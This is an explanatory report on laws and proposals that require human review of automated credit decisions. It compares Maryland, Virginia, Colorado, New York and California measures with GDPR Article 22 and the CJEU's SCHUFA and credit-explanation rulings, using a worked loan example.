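# Requiring human review of algorithmic credit decisions: the aims of the mandates and the evidence on human oversight of automated lending

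## How an automated credit decision is made and where a person can step in

An automated credit decision is an approval, refusal, limit or price for credit that a model or rule engine sets or largely determines. In the 1950s and 1960s, a loan officer normally judged each applicant, and few lenders used numerical methods systematically (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). Most consumer lenders now use scores. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed or enacted rules that add a human reviewer, who checks the model's output and can approve, change or reject it. They hope the reviewer will catch the model's errors and bias. Whether that happens depends partly on the stage at which the reviewer steps in and what information they can see.

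### One application, from form to answer

A fictional applicant asks a bank for a personal loan of $10,000 over three years. On the form she gives her income ($4,500 a month before tax), her rent ($1,000) and her employer. The bank then buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. Hers lists a car loan at $350 a month, a card balance of $6,000 and two late payments last year. Banks typically take income, housing and employment from the form and credit history from the bureau, according to *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

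Next comes the credit score, a number that ranks applicants by predicted risk of not repaying. The best-known American one is the FICO score, whose classic version runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind in the next 24 months. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation whose text dates from March 2007, explains how a modeller builds such a score:

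- The modeller gathers old accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. For ordinary borrowers "badly" often means 90 days late or worse.
- Statistical analysis picks out the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as past payment record, current debt or time with the same employer.
- Each possible answer earns points, and the applicant's points add up to the score.

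Machine learning models can combine an applicant's data in more complicated ways, but they too produce a number that a lender can act on.

A credit score by itself only ranks applicants by risk. To estimate the chance of default at a given score, the bank has to compare the score with how its own borrowers repaid. The FDIC chapter gives an example in which the bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank is seeing five in 20. The same score can therefore mean quite different risks at two lenders.

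Lenders apply policy rules as well as the score. Some rules disqualify applicants outright, and *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), mentions bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender and being a minor. Other rules test whether the applicant can afford the payments. The OCC sets no general ceiling, so suppose this bank refuses anyone whose monthly obligations would exceed 40% of gross income. The new loan would cost about $330 a month. Her credit report shows no monthly payment for the card, a common gap that banks typically fill with an estimate of 1.5% to 2.5% of the balance. At 2.5%, the card counts for $150 and her obligations come to 40.7% of income, while at 1.5% it counts for $90 and they come to 39.3%. The assumption in the rule engine therefore determines whether she passes. Suppose the bank uses 1.5%, so she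 passes.

The lender then applies a cutoff, the score at which its rules switch from refusal to approval. Managers choose it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. This bank's cutoff is 660 and she scores 652, which would normally mean a refusal. But some lenders send an application to a person if the score falls within a referral band, a range near the cutoff, or if the application meets one of a list of triggers. A bank that uses two scores may refer people who pass one and fail the other. The OCC handbook lists four results: automatic approval and automatic decline, which cover most unsecured loans, and "recommended approve" and "recommended decline", which generally go to staff. With a referral band from 640 to 680, this bank sends her application to a reviewer.

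If the bank still refuses her, US law calls the decision an adverse action, a category that also covers credit on worse terms. The bank has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her, and she is entitled to the specific reasons. Under the CFPB commentary, these must come from the stage she failed. If her score was too low, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If she passed the score and a person then refused her, they must come from the factors that person reviewed. If her score fell in the band, they must come from both. The bank may write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against her, which leaves her little to argue from if she wants a second look.

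### Who makes the score and who makes the decision

Up to three organisations have handled this application. The bureau kept the file, a scoring company designed the formula, and the bank chose the formula, set the cutoff and gave the answer. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2026), the trade group of the US bureaus, told Maryland legislators in a letter that bureaus are not scoring companies, and that neither bureaus nor scoring companies make the final decision or know each lender's criteria.

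The group was opposing a bill at the time, so it had reason to draw a sharp distinction. Federal law supports its position on the final decision. The U.S. Code (2022) requires a lender that refuses someone because of a bureau's report to state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. Bureaus and scoring companies are less distinct than the letter suggests, since the FDIC chapter describes bureaus running consumers' files through the scoring formula themselves and launching their own score, VantageScore, in 2006. A bank can also build its own model, making it both producer and user.

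A mandate may bind only one of the parties involved in a credit decision. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1399* (2026) applies only to consumer reporting agencies (the legal term for bureaus and similar firms). A reviewer at a bureau might notice that the car loan in the file belongs to a different person with the same name, but could not approve the application and would never see the 40% rule. The bank's reviewer can approve it whatever the score, but may be unable to find out why the score is low, because vendors sometimes refuse to share their formulas.

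### Four points at which a person can enter

Rules on human review differ widely in when a person steps in. There are four main options, and a single law can combine several of them, as the Maryland bill does with three.

- Before every decision, or before every refusal. Some bills ask for this, Maryland's among them: a person would have to check each automated evaluation within 24 hours and before any decision became final. If the rule covers refusals only, the reviewer can rescue a good applicant but never gets the chance to stop a bad loan.
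- Only in the referral band. Lenders already do this of their own accord, since it spends staff time on the close calls. The weak spot is the gross error. If the bureau has mixed up two people's files, the victim may score 150 points below the cutoff, and nobody looks.
- In a random sample, which the Maryland bill puts at 10% of evaluations or more. A sample covers the whole range of scores, so it can expose a fault that keeps recurring. It does nothing for the people whom the draw passes over unless the lender goes back and corrects their cases too.
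- When the applicant asks. Maryland's version promises a human review within 48 hours of the request. Here the caseload depends on who complains. People with an approval on good terms have no reason to, and some people with a refusal will not know that they can.

### Overrides and the two kinds of error

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the model's. In a low-side override, the reviewer approves an applicant the model would reject. Our applicant, who scored 652, explains that both late payments fell in months when she was waiting for an insurer to reimburse a hospital bill. She shows the paperwork, and the reviewer grants the loan. In a high-side override, the reviewer rejects an applicant the model would approve. For example, a man scores 710, but the reviewer turns him down because his employer's letter shows that his contract ends next month.

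Banks track low-side and high-side overrides as rates. Under the OCC handbook, the low-side rate is approvals below the cutoff score divided by all applicants below it, and the high-side rate is refusals at or above the cutoff divided by all applicants at or above it. If the cutoff is 660 and ten of the 200 applicants who score below it get loans, the low-side rate is 5%. Taken literally, the high-side formula also counts applicants who met the cutoff but were automatically refused under an income rule, so a high rate need not mean that reviewers are strict.

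Bank supervisors are wary of overrides. The FDIC chapter compares a high volume of them to having no cutoff, though it also notes that an override brings in information the score does not contain. The value of that information depends on how it affects the number of false approvals, which are loans granted to people who then fail to repay, and false rejections, which are loans refused to people who would have repaid.

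A lender can identify its false approvals but not its false refusals. If a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers default, it knows of 30 false approvals. It knows almost nothing about how the 400 people it refused would have handled the loan, because they left no repayment record on it. Perhaps 100 of them would have repaid, or perhaps 350. (A bureau file may later show how some of them handled another lender's loan, but on different terms.) Modellers try to fill this gap with reject inference, which means making assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved and adding these guesses to the data. The direct test would be to lend to people below the cutoff and see whether they repay, but the FDIC chapter dismisses this as too expensive to do just to improve a model.

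The same gap in the evidence makes reviewers hard to judge. When a reviewer refuses an applicant who passed, there is no repayment record that could show the refusal was wrong. Low-side overrides do produce repayment records, but only for people the reviewers thought were promising, who are not representative of everyone else below the cutoff.

### How a model can be biased

The most direct form of bias is using a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race or nationality on which the law forbids discrimination, or a stand-in for one. A postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. This is rarely visible in a single file, because the postcode looks like an ordinary detail, and the pattern appears only across many files.

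Bias can also come from past decisions. Kumar and colleagues cite testimony to Congress about lenders that made single women find a male co-signer for a mortgage. A model trained to imitate such a lender's approvals will reproduce its preferences. Training on repayment instead helps, but does not solve the problem, because unfairly rejected applicants have no repayment history to learn from. The data then include few members of their group, and those few may not be typical.

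The model may also estimate risk inaccurately for one group. Suppose that 5% of all borrowers who score 650 default, but only 3% of the recent immigrants among them do, because a short credit history lowers their scores. If 3% is also the general default rate at 670, a cutoff of 660 turns away immigrants who are as safe as people the bank approves. A model can also underestimate a group's risk. This is a version of a familiar problem. The FDIC chapter warns that a model built for one population may not fit another, and that banks should not rely on models developed solely for prime borrowers when lending to subprime ones.

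Unequal results are a somewhat different issue. Even when a model estimates everyone's risk correctly, a lender using it can refuse one group more often if that group has lower incomes or heavier debts. In law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group. Some jurisdictions forbid this unless the lender can justify the rule. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues could describe a general consensus that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 US law against discrimination in lending, covered disparate impact.

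According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the CFPB removed disparate impact from the federal regulation on April 22, 2026, and still bans neutral criteria that serve as proxies only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group. Personal loans are among the products most affected. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that a separate housing law still allows disparate impact claims over home loans and that state laws are unchanged. On October 29, Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association were challenging the change in court.

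Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race or sex except to test their own compliance, and few do so, according to Kumar and colleagues. A reviewer of personal loans therefore usually lacks the data to check whether the model disadvantages applicants of one race or sex.

### What the reviewer brings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. A reviewer with a long queue who sees "recommended decline" on the screen can agree in seconds, while disagreeing takes work and probably a written justification.

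Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. BankersOnline, a trade publication, describes loan officers who hesitate to rely on scores because they are used to trusting their instincts. An observer can mistake this aversion for healthy scepticism, and could distinguish the two only by checking repayment records.

Soft information means facts about a borrower that are hard to record as data, such as a hospital bill that explains a missed payment. It is the best reason to have a human reviewer, because the application form may have no field for it. But reviewers get this information through personal impressions, and BankersOnline asks whether an officer who overrides a refusal for a 37-year-old white man he feels he knows would do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score.

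## What American bills and laws require, and the reasons given

Maryland's House Bill 1399 would require more human review than the comparable measures in Virginia, New York, Colorado and California, but it would apply to credit bureaus, not lenders. Delegate Hill introduced it in February 2026, and it resembles House Bill 1477 from the previous year.

### Maryland: every evaluation, at the bureau

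The Maryland General Assembly bill would require review of every evaluation within 24 hours, review of a random 10% sample, and review on request. A bureau's algorithms would need an error rate below 0.5% "when compared to human review", and its data inputs would have to be at least 99.9% accurate. Its "discriminatory data rates", which the bill does not define, would have to stay below 0.1%. An independent firm would audit the bureau for harmful bias every quarter. Consumers could opt out of automated decisions and get an assessment without an algorithm. The state's Commissioner of Financial Regulation would have to require regular training for reviewers in how the algorithm works and in harmful bias.

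Under the error standard, the reviewer's answer counts as correct. If the algorithm and the reviewers disagree on six evaluations in 1,000, the bureau is in breach, even if the algorithm was right all six times.

The review provisions are also hard to reconcile. If a person checks every evaluation, a random check of 10% is redundant, unless the drafters wanted a second reviewer to check the first. The "expedited" review may take 48 hours from the request, twice the 24 hours allowed for ordinary review. Both problems would disappear if "subject to human review" meant only that each evaluation must be open to review. The bureau would then review a tenth of its evaluations, plus any that consumers asked about. But the 24-hour deadline makes little sense on that reading.

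The bill also leaves unclear whether the bureau would have to withhold a score until someone has reviewed it. It requires review "before a decision is final", but the lender makes the decision. Withholding the score could make a customer applying for a store card at the till wait a day, while releasing it first could let the lender refuse the customer before the review begins.

The state regulator doubted that it could enforce the bill. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the Office of Financial Regulation said it lacked the expertise to carry out some provisions and would need a consultant, at about $60,000 a year. Bureaus must register with the office but do not need a licence, which limits its power over them. Most are in other states, and the office could not see how it would protect a whistleblower when both employer and employee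 were outside Maryland. The note gives no estimate for extra enforcement staff because the office's authority was so unclear. It adds that bureaus might pass their costs on to small businesses that buy reports.

The bureaus' trade association opposed the bill. The official bill history, the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2026), shows a House hearing on March 10 and no vote as of March 11.

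### Virginia: a person behind every refusal

In the version that a House committee proposed on February 10, 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 999* (2026) required creditors to have a person review the application and approve the result before using an automated system to take an adverse action. The creditor had to give the reviewer authority to approve, modify or reject the system's output. A creditor that bought its system from a vendor remained responsible for compliance.

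Adverse action in the bill includes a refusal to lend on substantially the terms requested, so if someone asked for $10,000 and the system offered $6,000, a person would have had to approve that decision too. Applications approved in full would not have needed human review.

The bill did not specify what a review consists of. It set no minimum time, required no training and listed nothing the reviewer had to examine besides the application. A clerk who confirmed 200 refusals an hour would arguably have reviewed and approved every one, as long as the lender had given the clerk authority to withhold approval. The bill did require lenders to maintain policies "reasonably designed to ensure compliance", which might have given a regulator grounds to act. But it created no new basis for liability and added no remedies.

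As Delegate Cole introduced it on January 14, Virginia's HB 999 would have barred lenders from using automated systems to discriminate and from knowingly using close proxies, such as zip codes, for protected characteristics. Lenders would also have had to tell applicants about the system, assess it every year for bias and disparate impact, and keep the findings for at least two years. These credit provisions did not mention a human reviewer. The committee replaced all of them with the provision for a human reviewer, and the bill failed in February.

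The two versions would have addressed different problems. Suppose a lender's model marks down applicants from certain zip codes, and so refuses 40% of Black applicants but 25% of white applicants who are equally likely to repay. An annual assessment across demographic groups could reveal the gap. A reviewer who handles refusals one at a time would probably miss it, because each file would show a low score and a plausible reason. The annual assessment would not help a man whose file wrongly includes a stranger's car loan, but a careful reviewer might.

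### Colorado: a second look on request

Colorado made a similar trade, and there the result became law. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It imposed a duty of care on companies that built or used high-risk systems and required risk management and impact assessments. It also provided for appeals, with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act, and it never took effect.

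On May 14, 2026, after industry opposition and a lawsuit from the AI company xAI, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new act drops the duty of care and the assessments. It gives consumers notices, a right to correct their data, and human review.

The right to review applies after an adverse outcome, meaning a refusal or materially worse terms, if an automated system materially influenced the decision. A credit score easily meets that test when the lender compares it with a cutoff. The lender must then offer human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines meaningful human review as review by someone the company designates, who has authority to approve, modify or override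 the decision and who:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in conducting the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

The company does not have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose.

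Suppose the applicant who scored 652 lives in Colorado, and this time the bank refuses her automatically. She asks for a review and sends the insurer's paperwork about her hospital bill. A reviewer who only confirms that 652 is below 660 has defaulted to the output. To comply, the reviewer would have to consider evidence such as her payment records and the paperwork, and know whether the late payments were a principal factor in her score. The reviewer may still refuse her. She also has no right to a different score, because the act lets her correct wrong facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

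Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that the act has no general exception for decisions a person has reviewed, as long as the system's output remains a real factor. If a bank employee had already refused our applicant after considering her score, she could still ask for a review. A bigger gap is that the act excludes fraud prevention and identity verification, so someone whose application a fraud filter blocks by mistake may have no right to a review.

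The words "commercially reasonable" could have let lenders avoid human review altogether, since a lender might call any review too expensive. The Colorado Department of Law adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that make this harder. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors that determine whether a review is commercially reasonable include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support the refusal with specific evidence, which is presumably easier for a small cut to a card limit than for a refused mortgage.

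The deadline for the review also matters to someone who needs a loan. The department's August draft allowed 45 days from the request, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), while the Maryland bill allowed two days.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time.

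The act applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

### New York, California and Illinois

New York's two matching bills mention "meaningful human review" but do not require anyone to review individual applications. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the banking law* (2025) would require lenders to assess their automated tools at least once a year and before any material change that might alter the results. Someone "responsible for meaningful human review" would have to sign the assessment. The bill does not define the phrase or specify how often that person must review a loan.

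The assessment must test for accuracy, bias and discrimination, describe the training data and cover foreseeable misuse, and the lender must publish a summary on its website. If the lender finds discriminatory or biased outcomes, it has 30 days to tell the state's banking regulator, which must then order the lender to stop using the tool. The bill sets no threshold for how large a difference must be to count. These rules give the lender a strong reason not to find bias or discrimination, and the person who signs works for the lender.

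Lenders would have to tell applicants about the tool at least 24 hours before using it, and give the reason for a refusal within 24 hours, where practicable. An applicant refused because of incorrect personal information would have 30 days to correct it and appeal, though the bill does not say who would hear the appeal. National banks and other federally chartered lenders would be exempt. In the latest printed versions, the Assembly bill had reached the Codes Committee, and the Senate bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the banking law* (2025), was with the Internet and Technology Committee.

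California's regulations on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a business's use of technology if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A covered business must generally let consumers opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

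The California rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many systems may fall outside them because the underlying privacy law is limited in scope. This is a particular problem for credit because the privacy law exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what a bank knows about a loan applicant.

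The two states therefore give lenders different incentives. A lender covered by California's rules can avoid them by putting a competent person in charge of each decision, but in Colorado the same lender would still have to give the applicant a notice and, on request, a review.

Illinois Senate Bill 3777 regulates discriminatory effects and does not require a human reviewer. Compliance with a rule of this kind depends on how a system's decisions affect different groups, so having staff approve every refusal would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

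### What federal law requires

Under federal credit law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give reasons for refusing credit but does not have to have a person check the refusal or hear an appeal. If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors with the bureau. A successful dispute corrects the file but does not reopen the application, so the applicant has to apply again or persuade the lender to reconsider.

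To avoid duplicate notices, Colorado lets a lender send only the federal notice if it also contains what the state requires. At the department's hearing on October 26, people from the financial sector still worried about duplicate or conflicting requirements, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). The exception covers only notices, so a lender that uses it must still offer the review.

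The CFPB removed disparate impact from the federal credit regulation in April 2026, which makes the choices in Virginia and Colorado more important. A personal loan applicant who suspects that a neutral rule harms her group must now rely mainly on state law. Virginia's commission cannot fill the gap by regulation, because its credit rules may be no broader than the CFPB's. Colorado's older anti-discrimination statutes still apply, and the new act makes clear that using an automated system is no defence to a claim under them. But Colorado has dropped the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains, and an applicant who sees only her own refusal will struggle to discover a pattern.

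### Five aims and the objections to them

Supporters of human review have at least five aims. They want it to catch errors, prevent discrimination, give applicants a hearing, establish who is responsible for decisions, and treat people as more than data. The bills rarely separate these aims, but a review process can achieve one without achieving another.

Catching errors is the most explicit aim. Maryland's random sample is meant "to prevent false positives", although the bill does not define the term, which could mean either safe borrowers marked as risky or risky borrowers marked as safe. New York and Colorado focus on wrong facts in the applicant's file. These are easier to correct than wrong predictions, because applicants can prove that they never had a car loan listed in the file but not that they would have repaid the credit they were denied.

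Businesses object mainly to the cost. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. He asked that the rules not apply until at least 12 months after publication. The complaint about the missing estimate is fair, but without one, neither critics nor supporters of the rules can say whether a review costs more than the errors it prevents.

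Preventing discrimination was the main purpose of the original Virginia and Colorado measures, and it remains a purpose of Maryland's audits and training. On its face, it is also the weakest reason to require a human reviewer. Reviewers can seldom detect a biased model from a single file, and a lender has reason to fear that its staff will be inconsistent. If one reviewer excuses a late payment and another does not, two applicants with the same score get different answers, and the lender may face a discrimination claim that the model alone would not have caused. Supporters of review can reply that the model may already have been treating a whole group unfairly, but more consistently. Lending records are needed to determine which effect is larger.

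A hearing helps applicants who have something to say that the form did not ask about. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence serves this aim well, but Virginia's bill serves it poorly because the reviewer could approve the refusal before the applicant knew about it. Participants at the October hearing in Colorado asked whether a meaningful review should be judged by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the result. A careful review that confirms the refusal still gives the applicant a hearing. If the aim is to catch errors, however, and a lender's reviewers never change a decision, someone needs to find out whether the model is excellent or the reviewers are ineffective.

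The usual objection to a hearing is that it causes delay, but this objection is weaker when the applicant chooses to ask for one. Under the Maryland bill, people with good scores might have to wait too. Business groups in Colorado complained that they had too little time to prepare. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing law. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

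Virginia's approval requirement and New York's signature requirement aim to make a named person responsible for each decision, which makes it harder for the lender to blame the software. But a legislature can assign responsibility without requiring a reviewer. Virginia's original bill treated a lender using an automated system as having taken part in the decision, and Colorado's act divides fault between the developer and the company that uses the system. Both put responsibility on companies that can change the model, which a reviewer who signs off on hundreds of refusals usually cannot do. That reviewer may end up taking the blame for a system that someone else designed.

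The last aim, treating people as more than data, is the hardest to find in American texts. None of the Maryland, Virginia, New York or Colorado measures states it as a purpose, though it is more prominent in European law. Maryland's opt-out comes closest, because a consumer can ask for a human assessment without claiming that the algorithm made a mistake. But the person assessing her would probably read the same bureau file, and if that person judges risk less accurately than the algorithm, some good borrowers who opt out will lose loans they would otherwise have had.

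## European and British rules, and what counts as human involvement

The American bills require a company to supply a reviewer, whereas Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made without one. Lenders therefore need to know how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated. A clerk who confirms 200 refusals an hour might have satisfied Virginia's bill, but Article 22 may still treat those refusals as automated.

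### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Applicants do not have to invoke the right. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), reads it as a general prohibition, with exceptions where:

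- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore comply either by having a person take part in the decision or by automating it under an exception and offering human intervention afterwards to anyone who asks.

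The preamble's reasons for these limits include discrimination and errors in personal data. European authorities also draw on the idea that people should be treated as more than data. Datenschutzbehörde (2025), a decision by Austria's data protection authority, cites a legal commentary for the view that Article 22 is meant to stop people from becoming the "object" of computer programs.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

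A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. American bureaus made much the same argument to Maryland's legislators.

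The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The answer came on December 7, 2023, more than five years after her complaint. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

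- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble uses it broadly, and the judges held that it can cover calculating the probability that someone will repay.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and nobody disputed this.
- The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges concluded that the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

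The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank would then have to explain the score to the applicant, which it usually could not do, and the bureau that could explain it would have no duty to.

The CJEU therefore held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score and the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau then needs one of the exceptions. Germany's statute on scoring regulated the use of scores, not their production. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

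Under the judgment, human review at the bank does not by itself stop the bureau's score from counting as an automated decision. The judges asked whether the score was automated, and considered the bank's conduct only to see how much the score mattered. If a bank's staff look at every application but refuse 97 of every 100 people who score below the cutoff, the bureau may still be making automated decisions. If the staff read bank statements and refuse only 60, the bureau has a much better case that the bank does not draw strongly on the score.

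The judges set no percentage, and a high refusal rate is ambiguous. Staff who refuse 97 people may be deferring to the score, or they may have examined all 97 files and agreed with it. The bureau often cannot tell which, so whether it is breaking the law can depend on how staff at another company make their decisions.

### How much a person has to do

The SCHUFA judgment did not define what counts as real human review. The standard starting point is the 2018 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision,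 and should consider all the relevant data.

On the day of the SCHUFA judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information published a stricter reading in a press release, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023). Under this reading, the person making the final decision needs expertise and enough time to scrutinise the machine's proposal, and must be able to understand its logic and override it if necessary. The press release is not binding, but it indicates what one regulator would look for.

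Few banks could fully meet the Hamburg standard with a score they buy from a bureau. Even an experienced loan officer with an hour for each file cannot understand the logic of a secret formula, and the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information observed that lenders are effectively forced to trust SCHUFA's assessment blindly. The officer can check the data used in the score and look at evidence the score leaves out. Whether that is enough probably depends on how much weight she then gives the score.

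A Dutch case shows what evidence of human review a court may ask for. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but it had to prove that the review was real. The judges were not persuaded that it was much more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had.

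If the applicant who scored 652 against a cutoff of 660 had applied to an EU bank, the human review of her case could be token or meaningful. A reviewer who handles 200 files an hour, and so has 18 seconds to look at her score and the words "recommended decline", is almost certainly giving her a token review. A reviewer who reads her credit bureau report and bank statements, and has authority to approve loans of this size, is probably giving her a meaningful one even if he refuses her, because the test is his influence over the decision, not whether he disagrees with the model.

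Colorado's definition of meaningful review contains similar elements, but it describes the review that a refused applicant can request. Under Article 22, the quality of the review helps determine whether the restriction applies at all, so a bank has a reason to describe even a cursory check as a decision by a person.

### When a lender may do without a reviewer

A bank that admits its refusals are automated will usually rely on the contract exception, whose scope depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. On a strict reading, automation is never necessary, because a bank can always hire people to read applications.

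The Austrian authority took a more generous view in September 2025. On October 17, 2023, a man had applied online, through an agent, for an electricity and gas contract. He received a welcome email and, within a minute, a second email refusing him because of his credit standing. By his account, the bureau KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, on a scale where higher is worse. A later letter from the supplier suggested that the company automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or above.

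The Datenschutzbehörde applied the SCHUFA judgment and found that both companies had made automated decisions. It rejected the bureau's objection that the judgment came after the refusal, because the CJEU's interpretation of EU law normally applies to earlier events too. But it found only one of the two decisions lawful.

The bureau had broken Article 22 because it had no contract with the man and was not going to have one, he had not consented, and the trade law it relied on did not authorise automated decisions. The authority banned it from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions without his consent.

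The supplier's refusal was lawful. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month and had good reason to check credit before supplying energy on account. The authority assumed that each manual check would take 30 minutes, which it considered a low estimate. Checking 6,000 applications would therefore take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees, and the authority thought the supplier could not reasonably be expected to pay for that.

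This calculation probably overstates the cost of human review, because it assumes that staff would check every application. The supplier could have approved applicants automatically and sent only the refusals to staff. If the system refused one applicant in ten, staff would have had 600 files to review a month, which would take 300 hours, or less than two full-time jobs. The authority said, on another point, that people are very unlikely to want a favourable decision reviewed.

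The case also shows that review after a refusal can correct a score but may come too late. When the man complained, the bureau rechecked his score by hand and improved it. The supplier offered him a different, more expensive tariff in January 2024, but he had already signed a less favourable contract with a competitor. The authority held that the supplier had respected his right to human intervention, and it did not accept his argument that he should have been able to use that right before the refusal.

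In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the dispute over necessity. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Calculations like the Austrian one would no longer be needed, but applicants would keep the right to human intervention. The package was still a draft at the end of 2025, when the Hamburg office (HmbBfDI) completed its annual report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026). The part that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the changes to Article 22 are in a separate proposal and did not take effect with it.

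### The explanation owed to the applicant

A right to contest a refusal is of little use to someone who does not know the reason for it. In the leading case, described in SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a Viennese court later asked the CJEU what such information must contain.

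The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it can no longer decide the matter itself but must take it to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

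The company does not have to hand over the formula. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's summary of the judgment, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a clear enough explanation. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could write to our applicant, "Without the two late payments, your score would have been 671, and our cutoff is 660." She would then know to send evidence about the late payments. US law does not require this much detail.

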